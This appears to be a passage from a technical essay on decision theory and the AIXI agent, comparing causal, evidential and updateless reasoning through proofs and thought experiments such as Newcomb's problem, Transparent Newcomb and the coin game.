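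The proof assumes a "grain of truth", a form of realizability in which AIQI's mixture must include the correct predictor of AIQI's own future rewards. Those rewards depend on AIQI's future actions, which depend on the mixture, so the assumption is circular and not every mixture satisfies it. Kim and Lee show that it can be satisfied with a reflective oracle, which answers queries about programs that may themselves query the oracle. AIXI does not have this problem, because it predicts only its environment and computes its own actions.

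AIQI can also fail where AIXI would succeed. If AIQI learns from a history that another policy produced, it ends up choosing the actions that would be best if that policy continued afterwards. Kim and Lee prove that it can then remain permanently short of the optimum in a class of environments where a self-optimising policy exists, which by Hutter's theorem is enough for AIXI to succeed.

### Environments that respond only to actions

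Kim and Lee conclude that asymptotic optimality does not require an explicit model of the world, because an agent without one can be asymptotically optimal. The argument against exotic decision theories has the same form. Kim and Lee's inference is sound because its premise and conclusion concern the same kind of optimality in the same class of environments. The argument about AIXI likewise supports conclusions only about the kind of optimality and the class of environments that its premise covers.

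For all the agents above, an environment is a function that takes the history and the latest action and returns probabilities for the next percept. The probability of a whole history $h$ is therefore a product of two kinds of factor:

$$\nu^{\pi}(h)=\prod_{k}\pi(a_k\mid h_{<k})\;\nu(e_k\mid h_{<k}\,a_k)$$

Here $e_k$ is the percept in cycle $k$, and $h_{<k}$ is the history before that cycle. The policy $\pi$ determines how likely each action is, but it does not appear in the factor for the percept. Two agents that have behaved identically so far and now take the same action must therefore face the same percept probabilities, even if they would have acted differently in a situation that never arose.

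Transparent Newcomb breaks this rule because two agents with identical pasts can find different amounts of money in the second box. The same format also covers several agents. Kim and Lee extend their result to groups of AIQI agents, each of which eventually responds almost optimally to the others. Each agent treats the others as part of its environment, and they can react to its actions but not to its policy itself.

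The argument's conclusion is correct in these environments, and fairly unsurprising, because a prediction of the agent's choice can affect its reward there only through the actions the agent has taken. A rule that tracks the consequences of actions therefore accounts for everything that matters to reward. The theorems give no evidence about how well AIXI's rule would perform against a predictor that reads the policy itself.

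## Proofs about when the decision theories agree

Causal (CDT), evidential (EDT) and updateless agents with the same prior make the same choices in an environment that responds only to actions, so AIXI loses nothing there by using a plain decision rule. The proof first shows that CDT and EDT agree, because an agent's own action gives it no evidence about which environment it is in. It then shows that updating doesn't change the agent's choices, because a policy that was best in advance remains best after every observation.

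### Why an action is not evidence

Suppose the agent gives each environment $\nu$ the weight $w_\nu$ and then lives through a history $h$. The probability of $h$ is a product of action factors and percept factors, so by Bayes' theorem

$$P(\nu\mid h)=\frac{w_\nu\prod_i\pi(a_i\mid h_{<i})\,\nu(e_i\mid h_{<i}a_i)}{\sum_\rho w_\rho\prod_i\pi(a_i\mid h_{<i})\,\rho(e_i\mid h_{<i}a_i)}=\frac{w_\nu\prod_i\nu(e_i\mid h_{<i}a_i)}{\sum_\rho w_\rho\prod_i\rho(e_i\mid h_{<i}a_i)}$$

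where $\rho$ runs over all the environments. The action factors $\pi(a_i\mid h_{<i})$ are the same in every term, so they cancel. The same thing happens with the action the agent is about to take. Conditioning on it leaves the probability of each environment where it was, and the weights that EDT and CDT use are then equal.

In the example with a 3-bit and a 5-bit program, the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2. Say the agent expects to go right with probability 0.9 in either environment. The probability that it is in the 3-bit environment and goes right is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, and for the 5-bit environment it is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. Conditioning on going right divides both by their total, 0.9, which gives 0.8 and 0.2 again.

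The cancellation fails if the action is more likely in one environment than in the other. If the agent expected to go right with probability 0.3 in the 3-bit environment and 0.9 in the 5-bit one, the products would be 0.24 and 0.18, and going right would raise the probability of the 5-bit program from 0.2 to about 0.43. Newcomb's problem has this structure because the act correlates with the contents of the box. The researcher Paul Christiano made the general point in a reply to IAFF-User-111 (2015), *Some work on connecting UDT and Reinforcement Learning*, that EDT or UDT can differ from CDT only if one can infer more from the choice of policy than the causal effects of following it.

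Ellery Eells argued in the 1980s that even in Newcomb's problem, the act stops being evidence about the hidden state once the agent knows its own beliefs and desires. In his view, any link between the act and the state must work through these, so an agent that knows them learns nothing more from its act. Brian Skyrms objected that deliberation doesn't reliably bring an agent to this point. *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger 2023) offers models of deliberation that avoid the objection, and concludes that EDT and CDT conflict only for agents who expect not to be fully effective. This would widen the agreement between EDT and CDT by leading the evidential agent to two-box, so UDT would still disagree with both.

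### Why updating makes no difference

Take any history $h$ that the agent might reach. The value of a policy from the prior splits into two parts:

$$V(\pi)=P^\pi(h)\,V(\pi\mid h)+R^\pi$$

Here $P^\pi(h)$ is the probability of reaching $h$, $V(\pi\mid h)$ is the expected total reward given $h$, and $R^\pi$ is the contribution of lifetimes that don't pass through $h$. Changing the agent's plan from $h$ onwards affects neither $P^\pi(h)$, which depends on its choices before $h$, nor $R^\pi$, which depends on its choices in other branches. The change therefore raises $V(\pi)$ exactly when it raises $V(\pi\mid h)$, so a policy that is best from the prior is also best after every history it can reach.

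Backward induction gives the converse. The agent finds the best last action for every history up to the last cycle, then the best second-to-last action given those last actions, and so on back to the start. The alternating sums and maxima in AIXI's equation carry out this procedure, and no policy has a higher value from the prior than the one they produce.

The two-environment example shows the effect in numbers. Four policies begin by going right, and they differ in how they reply to the first reward:

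| Reply to a 5 | Reply to a 10 | Expected total from the prior |
|---|---|---|
| left | right | 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 20 = 12.8 |
| right | right | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 12.0 |
| left | left | 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × 10 = 10.8 |
| right | left | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 10 = 10.0 |

An agent that has just received a 5 knows that the 3-bit program is running, so going left is worth 6 and going right is worth 5. Under the prior, the chance of receiving a 5 is 0.8, so changing the reply to a 5 from right to left adds 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 to the expected value, whatever the agent does after a 10. Likewise, going right after a 10 is better by 10 once the agent has seen the 10, and by 0.2 × 10 = 2 in advance. Multiplying an advantage by the chance of reaching the history shrinks it but can't reverse it.

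*Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) presents AIXI as the choice of a policy, given a weight for each computable environment and the total reward of each policy in each environment. So AIXI already does what UDT recommends in these environments. This supports the argument against exotic theories by showing that AIXI doesn't need updateless reasoning there. But a UDT agent with the same prior would earn just as much, so the agreement gives no reason except simplicity to prefer one to the other.

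### Memory, repeated decisions and lifetime

The proof also assumes that the agent remembers what it has seen. Suppose the agent goes right, sees its reward and then forgets it before acting again. It can no longer choose one action after a 5 and another after a 10. From the prior, going right again is worth 12 in total and going left is worth 10.8, so it plans to go right. But just after seeing a 5, and before forgetting it, the agent would rather switch the plan to left. A single instruction now covers both branches, so changing it to suit one also changes $R^\pi$. More generally, without perfect recall, a plan that is optimal in advance need not be time-consistent, even though the agent's preferences over outcomes never change. Battigalli (1997) attributes this point to the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein.

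The agent must also meet each decision point at most once. Piccione and Rubinstein's absent-minded driver faces two exits that look the same and can't remember whether he has already passed one. Suppose that leaving at the first exit is worth 1, leaving at the second is worth 0, and staying on the road is worth 3. If he stays on with probability $p$ at each exit, his expected payoff is $(1-p)+3p^2$. The square appears because he uses the same $p$ at both exits. He reaches the second exit with probability $p$, so $P^\pi(h)$ depends on what he does at $h$.

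*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives realistic examples of agents with imperfect recall, such as programs that run in many places without sharing data and programs that are simulated before they are deployed. It also points out that an agent with perfect recall never gains by randomising and can compute its best plan in polynomial time, whereas finding the best plan without perfect recall is NP-hard.

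AIXI conditions on its whole history, which grows with every cycle, so it forgets nothing and never faces the same decision point twice. Its goal must also stay fixed. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent with a fixed lifetime is time-consistent, but one that always looks the same number of steps ahead may abandon its own plans. It does so because it later counts rewards that it had ignored earlier, which can happen without any predictor.

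### When the environment takes the policy as an argument

In a policy-dependent environment, the percept factor becomes $\nu(e_i\mid h_{<i}a_i,\pi)$. A change of plan at $h$, from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, can now alter the probability of percepts that arrive before $h$. The change in value from the prior is

$$V(\pi')-V(\pi)=P^\pi(h)\,[V(\pi'\mid h)-V(\pi\mid h)]+[P^{\pi'}(h)-P^\pi(h)]\,V(\pi'\mid h)+[R^{\pi'}-R^\pi]$$

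An agent that has updated on $h$ considers only the difference $V(\pi'\mid h)-V(\pi\mid h)$. This is enough in an environment that responds only to actions, because the other two terms are zero.

Transparent Newcomb shows how large those terms can be. Let $h$ be the sight of the million, let $\pi$ leave the thousand on seeing it, and let $\pi'$ take both boxes. Either policy takes the thousand if the other box is empty. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the three terms are:

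- 0.99 × 1,000 = 990 dollars gained by taking the extra thousand
- 0.98 × 1,001,000 = 980,980 dollars lost because the chance of seeing the million falls from 0.99 to 0.01
- 0.98 × 1,000 = 980 dollars gained because the agent more often finds the second box empty and takes the thousand

The total loss is 979,010 dollars, the gap between the committed agent's 990,010 dollars and the two-boxer's 11,000. Backward induction still yields a policy in this environment, but it accounts only for the gain from the extra thousand dollars and returns $\pi'$.

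### Causal and evidential agents over many steps

Everitt and colleagues study another way the proof can fail. In their model, percepts depend on actions as usual, but a hidden state $s$ may influence both the percepts and the agent's actions. The action factors then differ between hidden states and no longer cancel. They extend CDT and EDT to agents that act repeatedly in such a world, and find one natural extension of CDT and two of EDT.

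| Agent | Weight on hidden state $s$ | What counts as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Sequential CDT | $\mu(s\mid h)$ | the history |
| Action-evidential | $\mu(s\mid h,a)$ | the history and the next action |
| Policy-evidential | $\mu(s\mid h,\pi)$ | the history and the whole future policy |

Here $\mu$ is the agent's model of the world. All three agents treat their past actions as evidence. The causal agent has only one version because intervening on a future action gives no information about the present. If only one hidden state is possible, the causal and action-evidential agents agree, as the cancellation above suggests. The policy-evidential agent may still differ.

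In "Newcomb with looking", the agent may look into the opaque box before it chooses. For a predictor who is right 99% of the time, the model gives these values in dollars:

| Policy | Sequential CDT | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then one-box | 500,000 | 500,000 | 990,000 |
| Look, then two-box | 501,000 | 501,000 | 11,000 |
| Don't look, one-box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 990,000 |
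| Don't look, two-box | 501,000 | 11,000 | 11,000 |

The causal agent takes both boxes and is indifferent to looking. Both evidential agents refuse to look and take one box. The policy-evidential agent values looking and then one-boxing just as highly, but it can't carry out that plan because it would take both boxes after seeing the million, as in Transparent Newcomb. It treats its whole policy as evidence but still updates on what it sees, so it isn't an updateless agent. It also turns down free information, which an agent in an ordinary environment never has reason to do.

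"Newcomb with precommitment" reverses the advantage of foresight. Before the forecast, the agent may pay $300,000 for a contract that fines it $2,000 if it two-boxes. The causal agent values refusing the contract and two-boxing at $501,000, and signing and one-boxing at $700,000, so it signs. Both evidential agents value refusing the contract and one-boxing at $990,000, so they refuse it. The causal agent pays for the contract because it recognizes the benefit of being a one-boxer only while its act can still affect the forecast.

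The two evidential agents make the same choices in both of these problems, but they choose differently in another, where a parasite makes people sick and also makes them fond of cats. The agent has an even chance of being infected. It can go to the doctor for a cure, which lowers its utility by 4, or stay at home, where it may meet a kitten. Sickness lowers its utility by 10, petting the kitten raises it by 1, and infected agents are more likely to pet the kitten. Neither evidential agent would pet it, since petting is evidence of infection. The action-evidential agent values staying at home at about −4.3, so it goes to the doctor. The policy-evidential agent treats its plan not to pet the kitten as evidence that it is healthy, so it values staying at home at about −3.5 and doesn't go.

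This disagreement depends on a minor detail of the model. When no kitten appears, the agent still makes a second choice, which affects nothing and to which the model gives even odds. If that choice is removed, the same calculation gives staying at home a value of about −5.1 for the policy-evidential agent, and both agents go to the doctor. The example shows that the two versions of EDT can differ, but it is weak evidence about which problems they would differ on.

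Everitt and his co-authors judge a decision theory by how much utility its agents get. By that test, CDT fails in the Newcomb problems, and EDT fails in the kitten problem because refusing to pet the kitten doesn't make anyone healthier. They conclude that neither theory is the final answer for an agent that is part of its world. They also note that their causal graphs leave out logical connections, such as the one between an agent and an opponent that runs the same source code.

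### Treating a prediction as a simulation

CDT can come closer to UDT even when a predictor is present, if the predictor forecasts by running a copy of the agent. An agent facing the boxes then can't be sure that it isn't the copy. Jessica Taylor proved a general result of this kind in 2016, in *In memoryless Cartesian environments, every UDT policy is a CDT+SIA policy*.

Taylor's environments have states, actions and observations, and the agent has no memory, so its action can depend only on what it observes now. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), the agent divides its belief among the states that look the same to it in proportion to how often it expects to be in each. A policy passes the CDT+SIA test if every action it might take has the highest causal expected utility under those beliefs, given that the agent follows the same policy everywhere else. She proves that the policy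 UDT picks, the one with the highest expected utility from the start, always passes.

The proof considers a small change to the policy. After some observation $o$, the agent moves a small probability $\varepsilon$ from action $a$ to action $b$. To a first approximation, its expected utility from the start changes by

$$\varepsilon\sum_{s}N(s)\,[Q(s,b)-Q(s,a)]$$

The sum is over the states in which the agent observes $o$. $N(s)$ is the expected number of visits to $s$, and $Q(s,b)$ is the expected utility of doing $b$ there once and following the policy afterwards. The weights $N(s)$ are proportional to the SIA probabilities. So if a causal agent with SIA beliefs preferred $b$ to $a$, the change would raise the expected utility calculated at the start, and the policy could not have been the best one.

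*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) considers a causal agent facing Newcomb's problem with a perfect predictor. The agent thinks it is equally likely to be the predictor's simulation or the real agent. One-boxing puts a million dollars in the box if the agent is the simulation, and forgoes a thousand if it is real. The expected gain from one-boxing rather than two-boxing is therefore 0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 1,000 = 499,500 dollars, so the agent takes one box.

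They also consider a predictor that is right only 75% of the time. It flips a coin, fills the box at random on heads, and runs the simulation on tails. The agent might be real after heads, real after tails, or simulated after tails, and SIA assigns each a probability of one third. The causal advantage of one-boxing is then about $332,667. Before the coin flip, one-boxing has an expected value of $750,000 and two-boxing $251,000. The difference of $499,000 is 1.5 times the causal advantage, and 1.5 is the expected number of times the agent makes the choice.

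A policy can pass the causal test without being optimal, so the converse of the theorem is false. An absent-minded driver whose policy is always to exit leaves at the first exit and gets 1. If he stayed on just once, he would leave at the second exit and get 0. His policy therefore passes the test, though always staying on is worth 3. In a variant of the twin prisoner's dilemma, Cooper and colleagues find a policy that passes and has the lowest expected utility of any policy. An agent using CDT with SIA can keep UDT's policy once it has adopted it, but nothing in the theory leads the agent to adopt that policy in the first place.

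Piccione and Rubinstein published essentially the same theorem in 1997, as a comment on Taylor's post acknowledges. Another comment gives a parallel result for EDT, with a different rule for dividing belief among copies. Tewolde and colleagues report that the causal and evidential tests accept the same policies when the agent never meets a decision point twice in one run. When the agent can meet one twice, the tests may accept different policies, but both accept the policy that is best as judged from the start.

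All these results depend on the predictor behaving like a set of simulations. Cooper and colleagues describe each predictor by a function from the agent's policy to the predictor's response, and ask which predictors behave this way. Finitely many simulations can model a predictor exactly only if its function is a polynomial of a certain kind. If the function is continuous, simulations can approximate it arbitrarily closely. A predictor who fills the box only for agents certain to one-box has a discontinuous function, because the response jumps as soon as the agent has any chance of two-boxing. Cooper and colleagues show that for some discontinuous functions, no reasonable theory of where the agent is located will always make CDT compatible with the policy that is best as judged from the start.

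### How much the agreement covers

For environments that respond only to actions, the case for plain choice is a proof, so no thought experiment can overturn it. The proof doesn't depend on which universal machine defines the prior, so the problem of dogmatic priors doesn't affect it. But it gives no reason to think that the environments an agent will face respond only to actions.

Everitt and colleagues think that many don't. Employers predict whether staff are trustworthy, and parents predict what their children intend, often better than chance. With the usual amounts in the boxes, the predictor only needs to be right more than 50.05% of the time for one-boxing to have the higher evidential value. An artificial agent may face better predictors than people do, because others may be able to read its source code.

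An agent also cannot tell from its record of actions and percepts which kind of world it is in. Everitt and his co-authors show that any model with several hidden states has a counterpart with one hidden state, and that both give the same probabilities to every series of actions and percepts. The evidential agents behave identically in both models, but the causal agent may not. Whoever builds the model has to decide what belongs in the hidden state, and Everitt and his co-authors know of no general principle for doing so.

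## Newcomb's problem and related thought experiments

The proofs that the decision theories agree don't cover worlds with a predictor, so one has to work out AIXI's behaviour there case by case. In Newcomb's problem, its choice depends on a few bits of program length. In variants where the agent sees a result before it acts, AIXI makes the choice with the lower expected payoff, and almost nothing in its prior can prevent this. Philosophers disagree about whether making that choice is a fault.

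### AIXI's choice in a single game

Suppose AIXI plays Newcomb's problem once, with the usual amounts in the boxes, and its reward is the money it collects. The programs that fit its history so far fall into three groups:

| What the program does | Weight | Reward for one box | Reward for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fills the opaque box, whatever the action | $f$ | 1,000,000 | 1,001,000 |
| Leaves the opaque box empty, whatever the action | $e$ | 0 | 1,000 |
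| Fills the opaque box only if the agent takes it alone | $w$ | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

In the bottom-row programs, the opaque box's contents depend on the agent's action. AIXI's class of environments includes these programs, even though the predictor in the story fills the box before the agent acts. The chronological condition only stops a percept from depending on a later action, and the agent doesn't see into the box until it has acted, so a program can set the contents after the action.

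If the three weights add up to 1, one-boxing is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,(f+w)$ and two-boxing is worth $1{,}000{,}000\,f+1{,}000$. The difference is

$$1{,}000{,}000\,w-1{,}000$$

so AIXI takes one box exactly when $w$ exceeds 0.001. How the remaining weight divides between $f$ and $e$ makes no difference. AIXI may be nearly certain that the box is full or nearly certain that it is empty, and it will choose the same way. A less than perfect predictor changes little. If the contents match the action only 99% of the time, the threshold rises to about 0.00102.

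This threshold can be expressed in bits. Suppose the shortest program in which the box's contents depend on the action is $n$ bits longer than the shortest program in which they are fixed, both fit the past equally well, and no other program matters. Then $w = 1/(1+2^n)$.

| Extra bits | $w$ | Advantage of one-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | $499,000 |
| 5 | 0.03 | $29,303 |
| 9 | 0.00195 | $949 |
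| 10 | 0.00098 | −$24 |
| 20 | 0.000001 | −$999 |

AIXI takes one box with nine extra bits and both boxes with ten. This is a rough calculation from AIXI's equation, not a published result. Counting more programs would move the threshold. For example, a second program with fixed contents, the same length as the first, would lower it by one bit.

Switching to a different universal machine can easily make one program ten bits longer without changing the length of another, so AIXI's answer to Newcomb's problem depends on the choice of machine.

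AIXI's choice also depends on the amounts in the boxes. If the transparent box held $999,999, AIXI would take one box only if $w$ exceeded 0.999999. An evidential agent facing a predictor who is right 99% of the time would take one box if the transparent box held less than $980,000. A causal agent takes both boxes whatever the amounts if it is sure its act cannot affect the contents, but AIXI behaves like a causal agent that is unsure of this.

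### Whether AIXI would believe its action controls the box

People have defended both answers to this question online. One way to make the problem concrete is to let AIXI first watch the predictor play with 1,000 other agents. AIXI sees the predictor fill each box or leave it empty, then sees the player choose, and every prediction is correct. AIXI's own two boxes are in view the whole time, and nobody touches them before AIXI has to choose.

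Those who expect AIXI to take both boxes argue from simplicity. By the time AIXI faces the choice, its best programs will resemble physics and describe the predictor as an object that moves around, studies players and puts money in boxes. A program that makes the contents of AIXI's box depend on AIXI's action needs an exception to this physics. Specifying which box and which of AIXI's many actions the exception concerns makes the program longer. On this view, AIXI becomes more like a causal agent as it learns, because the exception looks more arbitrary the better AIXI understands everything else.

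The opposing argument starts from the 1,000 correct forecasts. If the players choose unpredictably, a program that stores the forecasts and the choices separately needs about 2,000 bits for them, while one that derives either set from the other needs about 1,000. This saving would multiply the program's weight by $2^{1000}$, far outweighing the penalty for the extra bits needed to specify an exception.

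Two quite different programs achieve this saving. In one, some trait of each player determines both the forecast and the choice, and in the other, the contents of the box copy the choice itself. Both account for all 1,000 games, so the games don't change the ratio between their weights. The games rule out a predictor who guesses at random, but AIXI can't learn from them whether its own action affects the contents of its own box. Only a record of AIXI's own games, in which it sometimes took one box and sometimes both, would distinguish the two programs.

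The argument from simplicity also has a gap. A program that resembles physics can compute the other players' choices, because those players are part of the world it describes. It can't compute AIXI's actions, which it receives as input. Any program must therefore treat AIXI differently from the other players, either by fixing the contents of AIXI's box regardless of the input or by waiting for the input to determine them. The second kind of program may well be longer, since AIXI saw the predictor fill the other players' boxes before they chose. But predicting AIXI's choice would require knowing the difference in length to within a few bits, and neither side has an argument that precise.

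Some defenders of one-boxing argue that, by definition, an agent that really believes it is facing Newcomb's problem expects the forecast to match its choice, so it should expect a million from taking one box. An evidential agent reasons this way. But AIXI can be certain that the forecast is correct simply because it is certain that it will take both boxes and that the predictor expected this. Its choice depends on what its programs print when they receive the action it doesn't take.

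Another, stranger kind of program gives AIXI a reason to take one box. It assumes a forecast, fills the box accordingly, and runs forever without printing anything if AIXI's action doesn't match the forecast. AIXI's equation counts only programs that print a percept, so a program that prints nothing contributes no reward. If programs of this kind that assume one-boxing have more than about a thousandth of the total weight, AIXI takes one box. Critics answer that the same program without the matching condition is shorter and explains the past equally well. That is correct, but a condition that takes fewer than ten bits is still enough to change AIXI's choice.

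### What a predictor could know about AIXI

AIXI is uncomputable, so a computable predictor can't run it. Suppose the predictor simulates each player for a limited time and puts the million in the opaque box only if the simulation ends with one-boxing. It will run out of time on AIXI and leave the box empty. The box would be empty whatever AIXI chose, so taking both boxes is correct even by the standards of one-boxers. An agent whose code began with an instruction to take only the opaque box from this predictor would get the million, because its simulation would end quickly.

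A predictor could instead predict AIXI's choice correctly by reasoning about its equation, as the calculation above does. If $w$ is below the threshold, AIXI takes both boxes whatever it believes about their contents, so the predictor leaves the opaque box empty. AIXI can follow the same reasoning, so it expects the empty box and collects $1,000. If $w$ is above the threshold, AIXI takes only the opaque box, so the predictor fills it and AIXI collects $1,000,000.

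If AIXI took one box, it would do so because it mistakenly believed that its action controls the contents. Both the action and the forecast follow from AIXI's equation. No program in its class can represent this shared origin, because none of them contains AIXI. Winning the million would therefore be poor evidence that plain maximisation can deal with predictors.

### Seeing the boxes first

In Transparent Newcomb, where both boxes are open to view, program length hardly matters. If AIXI sees the million, it discards every program that printed an empty box. The chronological condition prevents the remaining programs from making whether AIXI sees the money depend on an action it has yet to take. This rules out the bottom row of the table, regardless of the evidence.

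AIXI therefore compares $1,001,000 with $1,000,000 and takes both boxes. If it sees an empty box, it compares $1,000 with nothing and again takes both. Only programs in which taking both boxes reduces later reward could change its choice, such as a program that stops producing output when an agent contradicts its forecast. After AIXI has seen the million, such programs would need about a thousandth of the remaining weight to do so.

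Against a predictor who is right 99% of the time, AIXI can expect to earn $11,000, the same as a two-boxer, while the committed agent can expect $990,010. AIXI could learn everything about the predictor and still not adopt the policy that earns more, because it chooses each action after the percept has arrived, when taking the extra $1,000 is pure gain.

### The coin game

A perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On tails, the agent may take $10. On heads, the predictor pays the agent $1,000, but only if the agent would have refused the $10 on tails. Before the toss, the two policies compare as follows:

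| Policy | Payoff on tails | Payoff on heads | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the $10 | $10 | $0 | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = $5 |
| Refuse the $10 | $0 | $1,000 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 1,000 = $500 |

Refusing is better by $495. It has the higher expected value as long as the predictor is right more than 50.5% of the time.

If the coin lands tails, AIXI drops every program in which it landed heads, so it no longer considers what would have happened on heads. Taking the money is worth $10 and refusing is worth nothing, so AIXI takes it, while an updateless agent refuses. Over many separate games, agents like AIXI would average $5 per game and updateless agents $500.

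The case for refusing is harder to accept in the coin game than in Transparent Newcomb. In Transparent Newcomb, being disposed to leave the thousand makes an agent more likely to find a million in front of it. In the coin game, the agent sees tails half the time whatever its policy, and everything it gains from a policy of refusing comes on heads. An agent that refuses on tails knows it is giving up $10 for nothing in return. This makes the game a purer test of whether an agent should refuse to update.

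It also matters when the agent learns the rules. If AIXI hears them before the toss and can sign a binding promise to refuse, it will sign, provided it expects the predictor to honour such promises, because signing is an ordinary action that affects later percepts. If it hears about the game only after the coin has landed tails, it never had a chance to sign when signing would have helped. A UDT agent still refuses the money in that case.

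Suppose instead that on tails the predictor repeatedly asks the agent to pay $10 for the same toss, and that on heads it rewards only agents who would have paid every time. With $k$ demands, the policy of paying has an expected value of $500 - 5k$ dollars, so an updateless agent whose prior included this game would pay as many as 99 times. Someone who finds it reasonable to pay $10 once may still object to paying 99 times, although the same calculation supports both.

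### Whether the richer agents are more rational

Newcomb's problem has divided people from the start. *Dude, it's like you read my mind* quotes Nozick's 1969 remark that people "seem to divide almost evenly on the problem", with many on each side thinking the other is just being silly.

One-boxers ask why, if two-boxing is rational, two-boxers end up so much poorer. Causalists answer that the predictor has arranged to reward irrationality. A two-boxer almost always faces an empty opaque box, and so chooses between nothing and $1,000 and takes the $1,000. A one-boxer almost always chooses between $1,000,000 and $1,001,000 and takes the smaller amount. On this account, one-boxers are richer because they had better options, and they still chose badly. Paying people to believe that two and two make five would likewise make the believers richer without making the belief reasonable.

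Causalists can also imagine an honest friend who sees what is inside the boxes. Whatever the friend sees, they would advise someone who wants more money to take both. It seems odd to reject advice that one knows the friend would give in every case.

The comparison with the billionaire is inexact because the predictor's payment depends on a forecast of the choice under discussion, regardless of what the agent believes or which theory they follow. People who take one box out of habit or by mistake do as well as people who have read the literature. One-boxers therefore judge the choice itself by the payoffs, while causalists attribute the payoffs to something the agent could no longer change.

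*Two-boxing is irrational* gives another argument against the causalist, based on what a two-boxer could be trying to achieve. A two-boxer expects to get more money by taking one box, so the aim can't be to get as much money as possible. The only aim left is to get more than one *would* get by taking one box. According to the paper, such an aim justifies an action only if, together with the agent's beliefs, it leads to another aim that one can state without "would" and that the action achieves.

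The paper illustrates the principle with a man who wants to make more money than his rival would make in his place. He thinks the rival would make $1 million, so his plain aim is to make more than $1 million. He therefore rejects an easy deal worth $900,000 in favour of a harder one worth $2 million. Someone who has decided to take both boxes believes that the opaque box is empty, and therefore that one-boxing would bring nothing. Their plain aim is to get more than nothing. But they also believe that if they take only the opaque box, they will find $1 million in it. One-boxing achieves the plain aim too, so that aim gives them no reason to prefer taking both boxes.

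A causalist can reject the principle, as the paper acknowledges. The principle also comes close to assuming what it is meant to prove, because it accepts only aims stated without "would" and so decides in advance which kind of conditional should guide the choice. David Lewis, a two-boxer whom *Two-boxing is irrational* quotes, accepted that *if he takes* only one box, he will be a millionaire. He thought a rational agent should be guided by a different conditional, that *if he took* only one box, he would be a thousand dollars poorer than he will be after taking both.

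AIXI's calculation resembles Lewis's. For each program, AIXI compares the program's output after one action with its output after the other, and it gives the program the same weight in both cases. Hutter's equation builds in this comparison, so the resemblance isn't independent evidence for two-boxing.

### Schwarz's criticism of FDT

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that FDT leads to absurd choices once an agent knows what situation it is in. In one example, a blackmailer threatens to ruin a person who could end the threat for good by paying $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay. A follower of FDT refuses, because people who would refuse seldom get blackmailed. Schwarz objects that this person is already being blackmailed, so refusing can no longer prevent it.

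The example requires a blackmailer who predicts almost perfectly who will pay. Suppose that the blackmailer demands $1, that ruin is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and that the blackmailer threatens everyone who seems likely to pay and nobody else. If the blackmailer is right about 99% of people, those who would pay lose 99 cents on average, and those who would refuse lose $10,000. An FDT agent would then pay, like anyone else. Refusing is the better policy only if the blackmailer is wrong about fewer than roughly one person in a million. An FDT agent that refuses is therefore in a situation that such agents almost never face, but Schwarz's objection is about what to do in that situation, however rare it is.

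One reader replies in the comments to the review that the cases in which causal agents do better are rare. If predictions are perfect, these cases can't occur, because a causal agent never sees a million in the transparent box and a blackmailer never threatens an FDT agent. If predictions are merely very good, the cases are uncommon, and FDT agents still do better on average.

Schwarz accepts that purely selfish FDT agents often do better on average, but he doesn't think the average is the right test. He would rather compare how agents do across a wide range of decision problems, regardless of how they came to face them. By that measure, selfish causal agents generally do better. He admits that he can't prove his test is the better one.

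Another defender of FDT argued that a person facing the threat can't assume that they are real. They might be the hypothetical person whose reaction the blackmailer is considering, in which case refusing would prevent the threat from being made to the real one. Schwarz answers that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. A blackmailer who merely judges someone's character gives them no reason to doubt that they are real. The defence is most plausible when the predictor runs a copy that can't tell itself apart from the original, since even a causal agent then has reason to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

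Schwarz also describes a man deciding whether to have children, who knows that they would make him miserable. He values even a miserable existence, and he believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, he would probably not exist. FDT therefore tells him to have children, and he ends up worse off than a causal agent in his position. A commenter objected that the story needs an endless line of ancestors who all reasoned this way. Schwarz replied that in his version the link between father and son is only probable, and that he can't see any statistical sense in which FDT agents do better there.

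Whether he is right about that depends on whether one compares existing people or whole family lines. Among existing people, FDT agents are the miserable ones. But family lines that follow FDT are more likely to continue, and someone who values even a miserable existence might prefer to belong to one.

Some of the behaviour that makes FDT attractive doesn't require a new decision theory. Schwarz points out that a proud person who would rather be ruined than give in has a good causal reason to refuse the blackmailer, and that blackmailers will avoid such people. For AIXI, this would mean changing the reward but not the decision rule. That change wouldn't help in Newcomb's problem, where Schwarz's ideal causal agent still takes both boxes.

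Schwarz's most technical objection is to what functional decision theory requires the agent to suppose. If the agent's decision procedure outputs "both boxes", then the supposition that it outputs "one box" is a mathematical falsehood, and in ordinary mathematics anything follows from a falsehood. The agent could derive both that the box is full and that it is empty. Schwarz asks why the agent shouldn't instead suppose that it is the kind of agent who takes one box, since such agents are at least possible. AIXI avoids the difficulty because it treats its actions as inputs to the programs that model its environment, and a program can run on any input without contradiction. But this leaves AIXI unable to represent the fact that its own equation determines those inputs.

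### Thought experiments and standards of rationality

Transparent Newcomb and the coin game refute the claim that no agent can expect to earn more than AIXI in any world, including worlds that respond to an agent's policy. Simple arithmetic shows that other policies earn more in both cases, and one coherent counterexample, however contrived, is enough. The ordinary Newcomb's problem is less useful here, since AIXI may take one box or both depending on the universal machine. Causalists can accept the refutation, because they never denied that these other policies earn more. How often such cases arise is a separate question, which matters more to someone building an agent.

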